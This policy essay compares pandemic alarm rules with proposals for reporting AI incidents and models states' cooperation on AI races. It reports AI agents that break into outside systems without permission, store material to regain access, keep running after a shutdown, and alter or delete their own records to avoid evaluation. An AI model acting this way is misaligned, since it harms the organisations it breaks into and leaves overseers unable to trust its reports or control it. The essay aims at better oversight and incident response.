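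Another advantage is that a developer can switch a system off, whereas no health ministry can order a virus to stop. OpenAI ended the evaluation on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. Even so, it found one more running copy from the same family on 29 July, nine days after it had begun to contain the incident. Shutting down a model would be harder for an outsider. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy that nobody can recall.

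A fix also works only where people install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. The attack still disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

AI systems also have no natural reservoir, the animal population in which a virus survives between human outbreaks. Ebola keeps returning partly because it has one, and smallpox is gone partly because it infected only people. If a developer deletes every copy of a model, that model cannot return. This should make AI incidents easier to end, but two things can take the place of a reservoir. The first is material that agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found what earlier agents had stored and used it to regain access to an internal system. The second is any fault in the way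 developers train agents, which will carry over to new models. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Google became at least the fourth large developer in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to admit that one of its models had entered real systems, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*.

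### What makes it harder

Viruses sometimes mutate in ways that make a test miss them, but the mutations aren't a response to being tested. Some of the agents in July did try to hide. They researched ways to change or delete their own records because they wrongly expected the evaluation to check how they had reached their answers. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

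That share is too small to have hidden the attack, and METR could still reconstruct most of what happened. The share matters for an alarm because a lack of reports is reassuring only when the monitoring is reliable. If a country with good laboratories reports no cholera, it probably has none, but a company that reports no incidents may have agents that have learned to avoid its monitoring. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN AI Panel, says in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have learned to manage risk partly through incident reporting. She adds that this may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

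The other serious difference is speed. COVID-19 took weeks to spread through most countries, so a notice that reached other governments in a day or two would have left them time to act. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after about 80 minutes, but by then the damage was done. In incidents that fast, an alarm sent through a ministry and an international secretariat can't limit the first wave of harm. Only automatic monitoring and the technical staff who operate the systems could act in time. An international alarm could still help governments check whether the same thing had happened to them and prepare for the next case.

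A fast response also requires suitable tools, which the victim may have to get from the developers. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack commands. The team switched to a model with public weights that it could run itself, and OpenAI later gave it access to models without those restrictions. Vaccine makers face a similar problem when a government withholds virus samples, since defenders often need access to dangerous material.

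### The IHR's four questions

The four questions that decide whether a government must notify the WHO need only small changes to fit AI incidents, and two yes answers are still enough to require notification. Seriousness can mean harm to people or essential services, and spread can mean effects on computer systems in other countries. The answers in the table are based on what the affected organisation knew on the dates shown.

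| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | Medicare portal, 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Unclear, since the company was still checking customer data | Probably not |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes, through files that people in many countries use | Depends on what counts as spread |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Probably not | Probably not |

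The Hugging Face breach meets the test, and officials could have worked this out on 16 July, when nobody, including OpenAI, knew whose agents were responsible. A strength of the IHR approach is that officials can apply it before anyone knows the cause, as with the pneumonia in Wuhan.

The Medicare breach is a closer call. It was unusual, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It doesn't seem to have been serious. The portal held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign of a broader compromise. Whether Australia would have had to report the breach therefore depends on what counts as spread. It would have if it is enough that an agent in one country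 entered a system in another, but not if the harm must be likely to pass on to further systems.

The looser reading would produce a very large number of reports. AI agents do most of their work over the internet, where national borders make little difference, and nearly any misbehaviour by a new system is unexpected. The answer to two of the questions would therefore be yes for most AI incidents, however minor. The same questions rule out many disease outbreaks, because most involve familiar illnesses and stay local.

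Requiring a "yes" to the question about seriousness would have excluded the Medicare breach and perhaps the attack on Hugging Face. Incidents that do little harm are often the most useful to know about, because others can fix the same weakness before it does them more harm. The IHR's short list of diseases that states must report from the first case is a better model. A similar list for AI could include any agent that enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, which would cover both incidents without an argument about the meaning of "spread".

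### When the clock starts

The IHR allows 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify the WHO, but neither deadline starts when the event does. OpenAI would easily have met the 24-hour limit in the Hugging Face attack, since it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but that was nine days after the attack began.

In the Medicare case, Australia's government received the email 84 days after the breach, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. Its officials confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Under a 24-hour rule that started with their assessment, they could have waited until 16 September, the 90th day, to notify anyone and still complied. The 48-hour limit would have been stricter, because they noticed the email on a Friday and began to check it on the Monday.

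If the 24 hours had instead started when OpenAI's security team documented the breach, Australia would have heard by 13 August at the latest, four weeks earlier than it did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The low threshold for reporting a disease is based on the same reasoning.

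Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach. A reporting deadline could not have shortened that delay, because neither the company nor the Australian government had noticed anything. Detecting the breach sooner would have required better monitoring of the portal or of the agents while they ran. Kwon said OpenAI would add monitoring during training and was reviewing agents' tests back to November 2025. Albanese said Australia's investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

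The IHR place the duty to report mainly on the state where an event happens, because that state's doctors see the patients. In this case that was Australia, which could not report a breach it didn't know about. The IHR also ask states to pass on evidence of risks abroad when infected people or contaminated goods have crossed a border, and an agent sent from California to an Australian server is a fair equivalent. But the American government would normally have to learn of such an agent from its developer. The duty to report AI incidents would therefore have to begin with the companies, which have no duties under the IHR.

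## Reporting and emergency bodies for AI on the pandemic model

Anyone proposing an AI alarm system like the one in the International Health Regulations (IHR) has to explain how companies' reports would reach the people at risk. Some proposals leave this to governments, under treaties similar to existing ones, while others would require a new organisation.

### An emergency plan from existing treaties

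Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore (NUS), argued in a December 2025 TIME article, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, that governments already have the legal tools for an AI emergency and only need to agree how and when to use them. Truby finds these tools in four areas of law. The IHR let the WHO declare an emergency and coordinate the response. Treaties on nuclear accidents require quick notification when radiation could cross a border. Telecommunications agreements remove legal obstacles to emergency satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions give police forces 24-hour contact points.

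Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risks severe harm across borders and is more than any one country can handle. AI only has to be a suspected cause, which is sensible because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage, and investigators might need weeks to establish that AI was involved. Governments would agree on a severity scale, name a global coordinator, and connect their reporting systems so that they and companies could exchange essential information within minutes. In an emergency, they might slow down high-risk AI services, switch critical infrastructure to manual control, and use radio to reach people who could no longer trust what they saw online. He would run all this through the UN, partly so that countries with little AI expertise could get help, and he doesn't want a new agency.

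Governments could adopt some of these measures now, without a treaty. Truby wants every country to have a contact point that is staffed at all times. One would have cost Australia very little, and it would have been a better place for OpenAI to send its warning about the Medicare breach than an address for public tip-offs.

The international part is harder than he suggests, because the treaties he cites give nobody power over an AI emergency as such and can serve only as models. The IHR cover disease of any origin, so the WHO could declare an emergency over a pathogen designed with AI, but not over a collapse of payment systems. The nuclear treaties cover only radiation. Governments would have to negotiate the definition of an AI emergency, its triggers and the coordinator's mandate.

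The UN General Assembly has committed to finishing a treaty on protecting people in disasters by the end of 2027, according to RSIS's *International Disaster Law* (2026). The draft articles behind it would require a state to seek outside help when a disaster clearly exceeds its capacity, which is close to Truby's threshold. But an AI alarm is most useful before a disaster, and the articles are mainly about help afterward.

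In a later TIME article, summarised in the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby extends the plan to a superintelligent system that has escaped human control. He wants agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with the system. A single channel would make it harder for a persuasive system to play governments off against one another. However, every government and company would have to give up the right to deal with the system on its own, which is far more than states have accepted under the IHR.

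### Preparing for a crisis that changes minds

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about the present. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, they say they think binding international rules for AI are close to impossible while the United States and China put national advantage first and companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators. They think a crisis could change that, and they want governments to have plans ready if it does.

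Their evidence comes from three earlier crises. In the 2008 financial crisis, all the major economies suffered at once, officials understood how the damage was spreading, and central banks already had the authority to act. Lasting reforms followed. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led to changes in Britain but few internationally, because no international institution had jurisdiction. In their example of failure, COVID-19, governments blamed one another, scientific expertise became a political issue, and the WHO was too weak to take charge.

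For AI, governments would draft a treaty now and adopt it when a crisis created the political will. They would settle its scope and main obligations but write it in modules, so that they could choose the modules that fit the crisis. They would also agree on red lines, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, and prepare a response for each. National emergency powers would take effect automatically under set conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies at short notice and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to the courts and public scrutiny.

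Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in managing crises. Teams from allied countries' institutes would help diagnose an incident, as WHO teams do in outbreaks. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading developers, so they are a practical place to start. The new work would require more money. Britain initially gave its institute £100 million over two years.

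| | IHR | Truby | Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two of four questions answered yes, or one case of a listed disease | Risk of severe cross-border harm that no country can handle alone, with AI at least suspected | A red line or other condition set in advance |
| Who reports | States | States and companies | Companies, to governments and safety institutes |
| Who declares an emergency | The WHO's Director-General | Not settled, though a global coordinator would convene the response | National governments, partly through automatic triggers |
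| What follows | Non-binding advice | Emergency messages, slower AI services, manual control of infrastructure | Demands for data, temporary restrictions, expert teams, adoption of the draft treaty |
| If someone ignores it | No penalty | No penalty proposed | Existing national and international enforcement |

The automatic powers are the most valuable part of the proposal. A law requiring some action once the WHO raised the alarm would have made it harder for governments to wait in February 2020.

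The draft treaty is less convincing. Wilkinson and colleagues model it on the amendment that phases down HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, which negotiators had ready years before they adopted it in 2016. No sudden crisis prompted its adoption, so the case supports drafting early but not the idea that a shock produces agreement. States would also have to agree on obligations and the outlines of enforcement before a crisis, when Wilkinson and colleagues think agreement is nearly impossible. They argue that states negotiate more freely over a text that doesn't yet bind them. That may be true, but the Pandemic Agreement suggests that states can leave the hardest bargain unfinished even after a crisis that killed millions.

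### When to raise the alarm

Neither of the 2026 incidents would have met Truby's definition of an emergency, because the companies and agencies involved could deal with them. Governments would need another rule for events that call for a warning but not emergency powers.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes eight criteria for officials to use in deciding whether to escalate an incident. They would first ask whether AI was a cause and how confident they are that it was. They would escalate at once, without waiting for proof of harm, if an AI system helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a model's weights were removed from its developer's control, or if the developer lost control of the system. They would also consider whether containing the incident requires international coordination. They would then escalate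 the incident, issue an alert, or drop it.

The alert improves on the IHR, which still have no level of alarm below an international health emergency. After the Medicare breach, an alert could have prompted other governments to check their own portals without suggesting that an emergency was under way.

"Loss of developer control" needs a narrow definition, though. If it covered every case of an agent doing something its developer forbade, officials would have to escalate many trivial events. The Hugging Face attack would fit almost any definition, but on 16 July nobody knew that the attackers were a developer's agents, so officials would have had to rely on the other criteria.

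Companies' own thresholds are not yet a good substitute. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies say when a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. The same ability could set off an alarm at one company and not at another. National systems have more in common than one might expect. China is extending its general emergency framework, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the prevention and warning phases closely match the safety policies of leading developers, with tests for dangerous abilities before release and precautions planned for each level. Similar national plans would make it easier for governments to agree on a joint alarm, even if they don't trust each other.

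### A WHO for AI, or parts of one

Several former leaders want a permanent body. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. These precedents are good evidence that states can cooperate against a serious danger, but they suggest very different powers for an AI body.

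CoinGeek reports that both had signed a call for international red lines on AI in September 2025. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson had also repeated a 2023 demand by the Elders, a group of former leaders, for an international AI safety body. She had pointed out that the commitments companies and governments made at the Seoul AI summit were voluntary. A declaration published by The Elders gives the UN "an essential role". Its signatories include Gro Harlem Brundtland, who ran the WHO during SARS, and Helen Clark, who co-led the review of the COVID-19 response, so some supporters of an international approach know the health system's failures well.

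NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes that a coalition of willing states, scientific bodies, civil society groups and responsible companies begin work on an international agency. The coalition could build on the existing network of AI institutes without waiting for every country to agree. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD chief of staff, also argues that governments can move quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA). Oil importers founded the IEA in 1974, the year after the Arab oil embargo began, and agreed to hold emergency stocks and, if supplies fell by at least 7%, to cut consumption and share oil. The WHO's members have never agreed to comparable duties triggered by a health emergency. However, the IEA's founders had just been through a shortage and knew exactly what they wanted to share.

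Critics of a "WHO for AI" usually warn that the phrase covers too much. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* advises the UN not to create a broad AI agency without a specific mandate. The WHO alerts countries to outbreaks, but it also sets standards, trains officials and fights particular diseases, and other organisations do much of the work on preparedness and vaccines. Governments could copy the useful functions for AI separately.

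One such part is outside monitoring of how prepared countries are. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up the year before, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Governments did little in the three months before COVID-19 appeared. An AI version could use criteria like those in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026): whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have agreed how to work together, and whether they have held an exercise involving AI since 2024. These are easy to check, but they may not predict how well a country will cope. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. Exercises are probably more informative than plans, because officials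 find out who responds when contacted. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by an aid worker with five years' experience of emergencies, likewise treats preparation as more an institutional problem than a technological one.

Shared funding has a better record. Governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to pay for vaccines that companies had little commercial reason to develop. CEPI was funding work on COVID-19 vaccines by late January 2020, before most governments had taken the disease seriously. An AI fund could pay for security fixes to widely used free software whose maintainers lack money, and for the shared forensic laboratories that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for countries without their own. The fund could start with a few donors and would need no power over developers.

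Sharing access to AI models is harder to arrange. Ho and his co-authors proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread the benefits of advanced AI, modelled partly on Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines. The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement goes further, because poorer countries have virus samples to trade for vaccines. In AI, the richest countries hold both the dangerous material and the defences. A poorer country can offer records of attacks on its own systems or agree to common safety rules, but a developer usually needs neither, so the country would be relying largely on generosity unless it had a stronger bargaining position.

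### What companies must already report

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, counts three jurisdictions that require reports of AI incidents: the EU, California and New York.

| | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Under its code of practice, two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
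| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

EU law requires serious incidents to be reported without undue delay, but the specific deadlines come from a voluntary code. Most of the large developers have signed the code.

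These laws can apply to foreign companies, but none of the three appears to require anyone to warn a government outside its jurisdiction. An American company that sells an advanced model in Europe has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the AI Office and national authorities can share what they learn within the EU. California's law lets officials pass reports to the federal government, which has no general duty to send them abroad.

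The laws also apply mainly to grave events. In California, a developer must report loss of control if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model if the deception substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent reading some statistics on an Australian portal probably met neither test. OpenAI may have had no duty under any of these laws to tell Australia about it.

A report also does little good if nobody has planned how to respond to it. The Future Society points out that the United States has no federal plan for responding to an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

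### Through governments or straight from companies

Governments could base new duties for states on existing law, starting with a principle that the International Court of Justice applied in 1949. The court held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters had done to British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. To meet a similar duty to warn about an AI agent, a government would first have to make the developer report to it. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is a closer model, since it requires governments to report accidents at private plants under their jurisdiction as well as at their own. Aviation law offers a useful addition to the state duties covered in *International Disaster Law* and the nuclear treaties. Under the rules of the Chicago Convention, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists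 among existing treaties, the country where an aircraft crashes must notify the country where it was designed, and both can take part in the investigation.

For AI, a developer would report to its own government, which would tell the affected country and a UN coordinator. If the developer and the government each had 24 hours, the warning would arrive only a day later than one the developer sent directly. The advantage is that governments can compel companies to report and punish those that don't.

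In the other design, companies would report directly to a new organisation. It could warn the victim without going through two foreign ministries, and it could compare incidents across developers, which no single company or government can do well at present. But an international organisation can't compel a company to do anything unless a government gives its demands legal force. Governments could combine the two designs by accepting a report to the new organisation in place of several national ones, much as California already allows its officials to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

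Fear of penalties would weaken both designs. If governments pass on the reports, the American government would have to disclose the failures of some of its most valuable companies to readers that include China. It would be tempted to hide them, much as China was in January 2020. A separate organisation could promise confidentiality. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976, because pilots might not confide in the regulator that can suspend their licences. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Many AI incidents could also be reported confidentially. Australia, for example, could have fixed its portal without knowing whose agent had entered it. But neither design can remove the economic damage that governments fear, or companies' worries about customers and lawsuits. Companies would therefore need some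 reward for reporting, such as earlier warnings about other companies' incidents.

Neither design attaches consequences to an alarm. Truby's coordinator could convene governments, and a new organisation could publish a warning, but both could be as easy to ignore as the WHO was. Governments can fix this by writing the consequences into national law beforehand, as Wilkinson and colleagues propose. But the WHO's Emergency Committee hesitated even over an alarm that bound nobody, and officials who knew that their declaration would shut down a major AI service might hesitate longer. It would be safer to attach modest duties to an early alert, such as preserving records and checking for the same weakness, and to reserve shutdowns for the most serious cases.

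Unequal help is the failure both designs are least likely to prevent. COVAX, the scheme to share COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and shipped its billionth in January 2022. In an AI crisis, expert staff and unrestricted models for analysing an attack would be scarce. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to such models, but a hospital in a poor country might not get the same access. Truby's UN system would include that hospital's government from the start, though the UN has little money. Rapid-response teams from allied countries would probably be more skilled but serve fewer people. Either design would work better if developers promised in advance to reserve model access for the defence of whoever an incident hits, as flu vaccine makers promise the WHO part of their production.

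Governments could instead require a developer to tell any organisation that its agents enter without permission, wherever it is, within a day or two of finding out. This simpler alternative matters for premise 4. Many countries already require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose. A similar rule for AI developers would have given Australia its warning in August without an emergency committee, a UN coordinator or a treaty. But an international body would still have to warn everyone the agents hadn't reached yet.

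## Why states cooperate on some global problems and not on others

By February 2020, the WHO had declared COVID-19 an emergency, but governments mostly waited to act. They have received IPCC reports on climate change since 1990, and emissions have kept rising. Governments could respond the same way to a report or an alarm about AI, because a state's response to a warning depends on what it would gain by acting and what it expects other states to do.

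Economists describe many global problems as a shortage of global public goods, which benefit every country once they exist, including countries that did nothing to provide them. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, sorts these goods in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) by whose effort decides the result. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) gives examples. One country could protect everyone by building a system to deflect an asteroid. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of many countries but not on every one of them, since some, such as Monaco, emit too little to matter. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, which takes every country's effort because the virus can spread again from any place that still has it. Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, where states have to agree not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons.

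### Three games for ten states

Suppose ten equal states each decide, once and at the same time, whether to make an effort that costs 5. No state can punish or pay another.

In the emissions game, the benefit depends on the states' total effort. Acting takes 5 from a state and yields 2 to every state, including itself, so a state that acts alone has a net loss of 3. If all ten act, each receives 20, for a net gain of 15. But a state that does nothing while the other nine act gains 18. Whatever the others do, each state is 3 better off doing nothing, so self-interested states all do nothing and end up with 0 instead of 15. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and a state that benefits from the others' effort while doing nothing itself is free riding.

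In the eradication game, each state gets a benefit of 8 only if all ten act. If the other nine act, a state nets 3 by acting and 0 by doing nothing, so it has no reason to cheat. If any of the other nine fails to act, a state that acts gets no benefit and loses the 5 it put in. States in this position need assurance that the others will act more than they need penalties for failing to act.

In the restraint game, states cooperate by holding back, for example by not building a weapon. The payoffs are the same as in the eradication game, except that a state gets 6 if it is the only one not to hold back, compared with 3 if it holds back like the others. Restraint therefore fails, even though every state would prefer that they all hold back rather than all race.

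| | The other nine act | Nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 15 for acting, 18 for not | −3 for acting, 0 for not |
| Eradication | 3 for acting, 0 for not | −5 for acting, 0 for not |
| Restraint | 3 for holding back, 6 for breaking ranks | −5 for holding back, 0 for not |

In the eradication game, a trustworthy announcement that the other nine states are ready is enough to secure cooperation. In the other two games, the same announcement makes cheating safer, and states will cooperate only if something changes the payoffs. In slides on the Paris Agreement, Barrett says the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. He thinks negotiators went wrong by treating climate as a prisoner's dilemma and then relying on voluntary contributions to solve it.

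### Which game is AI?

AI involves all of these problems. Safety research can resemble the asteroid case, since one laboratory's method for detecting deception would help every developer if it were published. Keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them is closer to eradication. If four developers guard models that could help someone make a pathogen, their precautions achieve little once a fifth puts an equally capable model online.

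Accidents are somewhere in between. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. If four of them cut their own risk to 1%, the total falls to 8.7%, most of which comes from the fifth developer. The four could not reduce the total this much in a pure weakest-link problem, but even if they eliminated their own risk, the fifth developer's 5% would remain.

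The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that all disasters are equally bad and that the fifth developer doesn't speed up when the others become careful. The most important assumption is that the developers' risks are independent. If instead all five used the same flawed training method and their disasters had a single cause, the total risk would be 5% at the start and still 5% after four developers had cut theirs, because the fifth could still cause the disaster. The least careful developer therefore matters more when developers' methods are more alike.

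The race to build the most capable AI systems is a restraint game, because states that hold back give up a chance at a prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how large some people think that prize is. In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even such a system would struggle to overcome, and other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. But states act on how large they believe the prize is, and a country that refuses to cooperate on emissions or vaccination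 gains nothing comparable. On this point, arms control is a closer analogy for AI than climate change or pandemics.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing developers would give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

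A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams take the same precautions, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

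*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Suppose µ is 1, meaning that differences in ability can matter as much as dropping every precaution. The risk is then 50% for two teams that are bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and 80% for five. If enmity falls by half (*e* = 0.5), the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

These figures are no guide to the real risk, because the values are arbitrary and the teams choose only once. In the model, the risk is lower when there are few teams and when losing isn't terrible. AI has an advantage over climate change in the number of teams, since climate change involves nearly 200 governments. More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. If every team knows everyone's capability, the risk rises to 67% for two bitter rivals and 83% for five, because a leader that sees a rival close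 behind gives up more safety to stay ahead.

### Smallpox and the value of a finish line

The WHO began its intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home, but they still had to vaccinate people and watch their borders until it was gone everywhere. That gave them a reason to help pay for vaccination in poorer countries, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. The vaccine also suited the campaign because it didn't need refrigeration and independent centres checked its quality, as *Towards the endgame and beyond* explains.

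Even with these advantages, success was not automatic. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* describes how free riding can return near the end of an eradication campaign. As a disease becomes rare, the chance of catching it approaches zero but the vaccine's small risk stays the same, so people lose their personal motive to be vaccinated when eradication is close. Smallpox teams avoided this problem by finding each remaining outbreak and vaccinating the people near it, which required far fewer volunteers than vaccinating everyone.

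The AI counterpart would be to help weak links that lack means. A smaller developer with poor security could accept staff and tools from a richer one, and the richer one would benefit too, because a stolen model can endanger everyone. This help would not restrain a developer that is able to be careful but prefers to move fast. The smallpox campaign also had an end point, after which states could stop paying. Restraint in AI has no end in sight, and abandoning it gets cheaper every year as chips and training methods improve.

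Cooperation on smallpox later also required restraint, because states had to refrain from turning the virus into a weapon. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but secretly produced smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme. The convention had no inspectors, and the weapon became more valuable as other countries stopped vaccinating. The Soviet government therefore had an incentive to cheat on the ban even though it had also had an incentive to pay to end the disease.

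### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every UN member eventually joined, and together they have phased out nearly all the substances the protocol covers. They did this even though protecting the ozone layer, like cutting emissions, depends on countries' total effort and so might have led to the same free riding.

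One reason was cost. Anomaly points out that CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, whereas cleaner energy was much more expensive than fossil fuels when he wrote in 2009. Official American analysis at the time of the protocol found that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States more than it cost, even if no other country made cuts. In the emissions game, a state in this position gets back more than 5 from its own effort, so it has no reason to wait for the others.

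AI has no close equivalent to the substitutes for CFCs. Specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, can provide some of the benefits with much less risk of loss of control. But customers and armies want systems that can do many kinds of work with little supervision, and those same abilities make the systems hard to control. Even good substitutes can cause new problems. The HFCs that replaced CFCs, for example, warm the climate.

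Once enough countries had joined, governments also restricted trade with those that stayed out. Suppose that in the emissions game each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 1, and ignore what they cost the member. Joining still costs a state 3, so it gains nothing by joining if there are three members or fewer. With four members, staying out costs it 4, so it does better to join. The protocol took effect only after at least eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a country that joined early did not risk acting almost alone.

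Restricting access to chips may be an even stronger way to enforce cooperation on AI, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, many of them in Taiwan. Losing access to chips would hurt a developer more than almost any tariff. But since 2022 the United States has used export controls mainly to keep China behind, and a sanction can induce restraint only if the target can end it by complying. China is also building its own chip industry, which will weaken the threat over time. Using chip restrictions against the United States would be even harder, because its companies design most of the best chips. Control of Taiwan's factories would also be valuable in itself, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

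Governments also used payments to win cooperation on protecting the ozone layer. In 1990 they created a fund to cover the extra costs that poorer countries faced in giving up CFCs, and China and India joined the Montreal Protocol soon afterwards. In the AI race, though, the companies and states that would have to hold back are among the richest in the world.

Profit-sharing could play a similar role among developers. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the idea by building on the racing model of Armstrong and his co-authors. If the losers receive part of the winnings, they lose less when a rival succeeds, which lowers enmity. This could work between companies that mostly want money, but a government that shares a military advantage with its rival no longer has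 one.

Payments are a better fit for incident reporting. Welsh's *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a fund that the World Bank designed after the 2014 Ebola outbreak to partly compensate countries for the costs of declaring an outbreak. A similar fund could compensate small companies or poor countries that lose business because they report an AI incident. Welsh thinks free riding has been less of a problem in pandemics than competition for scarce goods such as vaccines and virus samples. Countries could come to compete in the same way for access to the best AI models for defence.

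### Kyoto, Paris and climate clubs

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* argues that a treaty that cuts emissions substantially has to give countries reasons to accept deep commitments, to stay in, and to comply. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did poorly on all three. It set targets only for the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could free ride, and the wealthy had no assurance that their own cuts would solve the problem. There was a fair reason to exempt poor countries, which had contributed least to the warming. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, on course to miss its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by not taking part in that period. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas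 and Kemp, 2020) notes that Kyoto also took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

Kyoto's narrow coverage would be a much smaller defect in an AI treaty. An agreement among a few states could cover nearly all development of advanced AI if it included both the United States and China. Other countries would matter mainly because developers might move there.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, and the others review it. Negotiators kept the legal obligations few so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States has since left twice. Cihon and colleagues see a general trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, and think a central body is unlikely to have both. Barrett observes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that even a country willing to do its share may hold back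 without assurance that others will follow.

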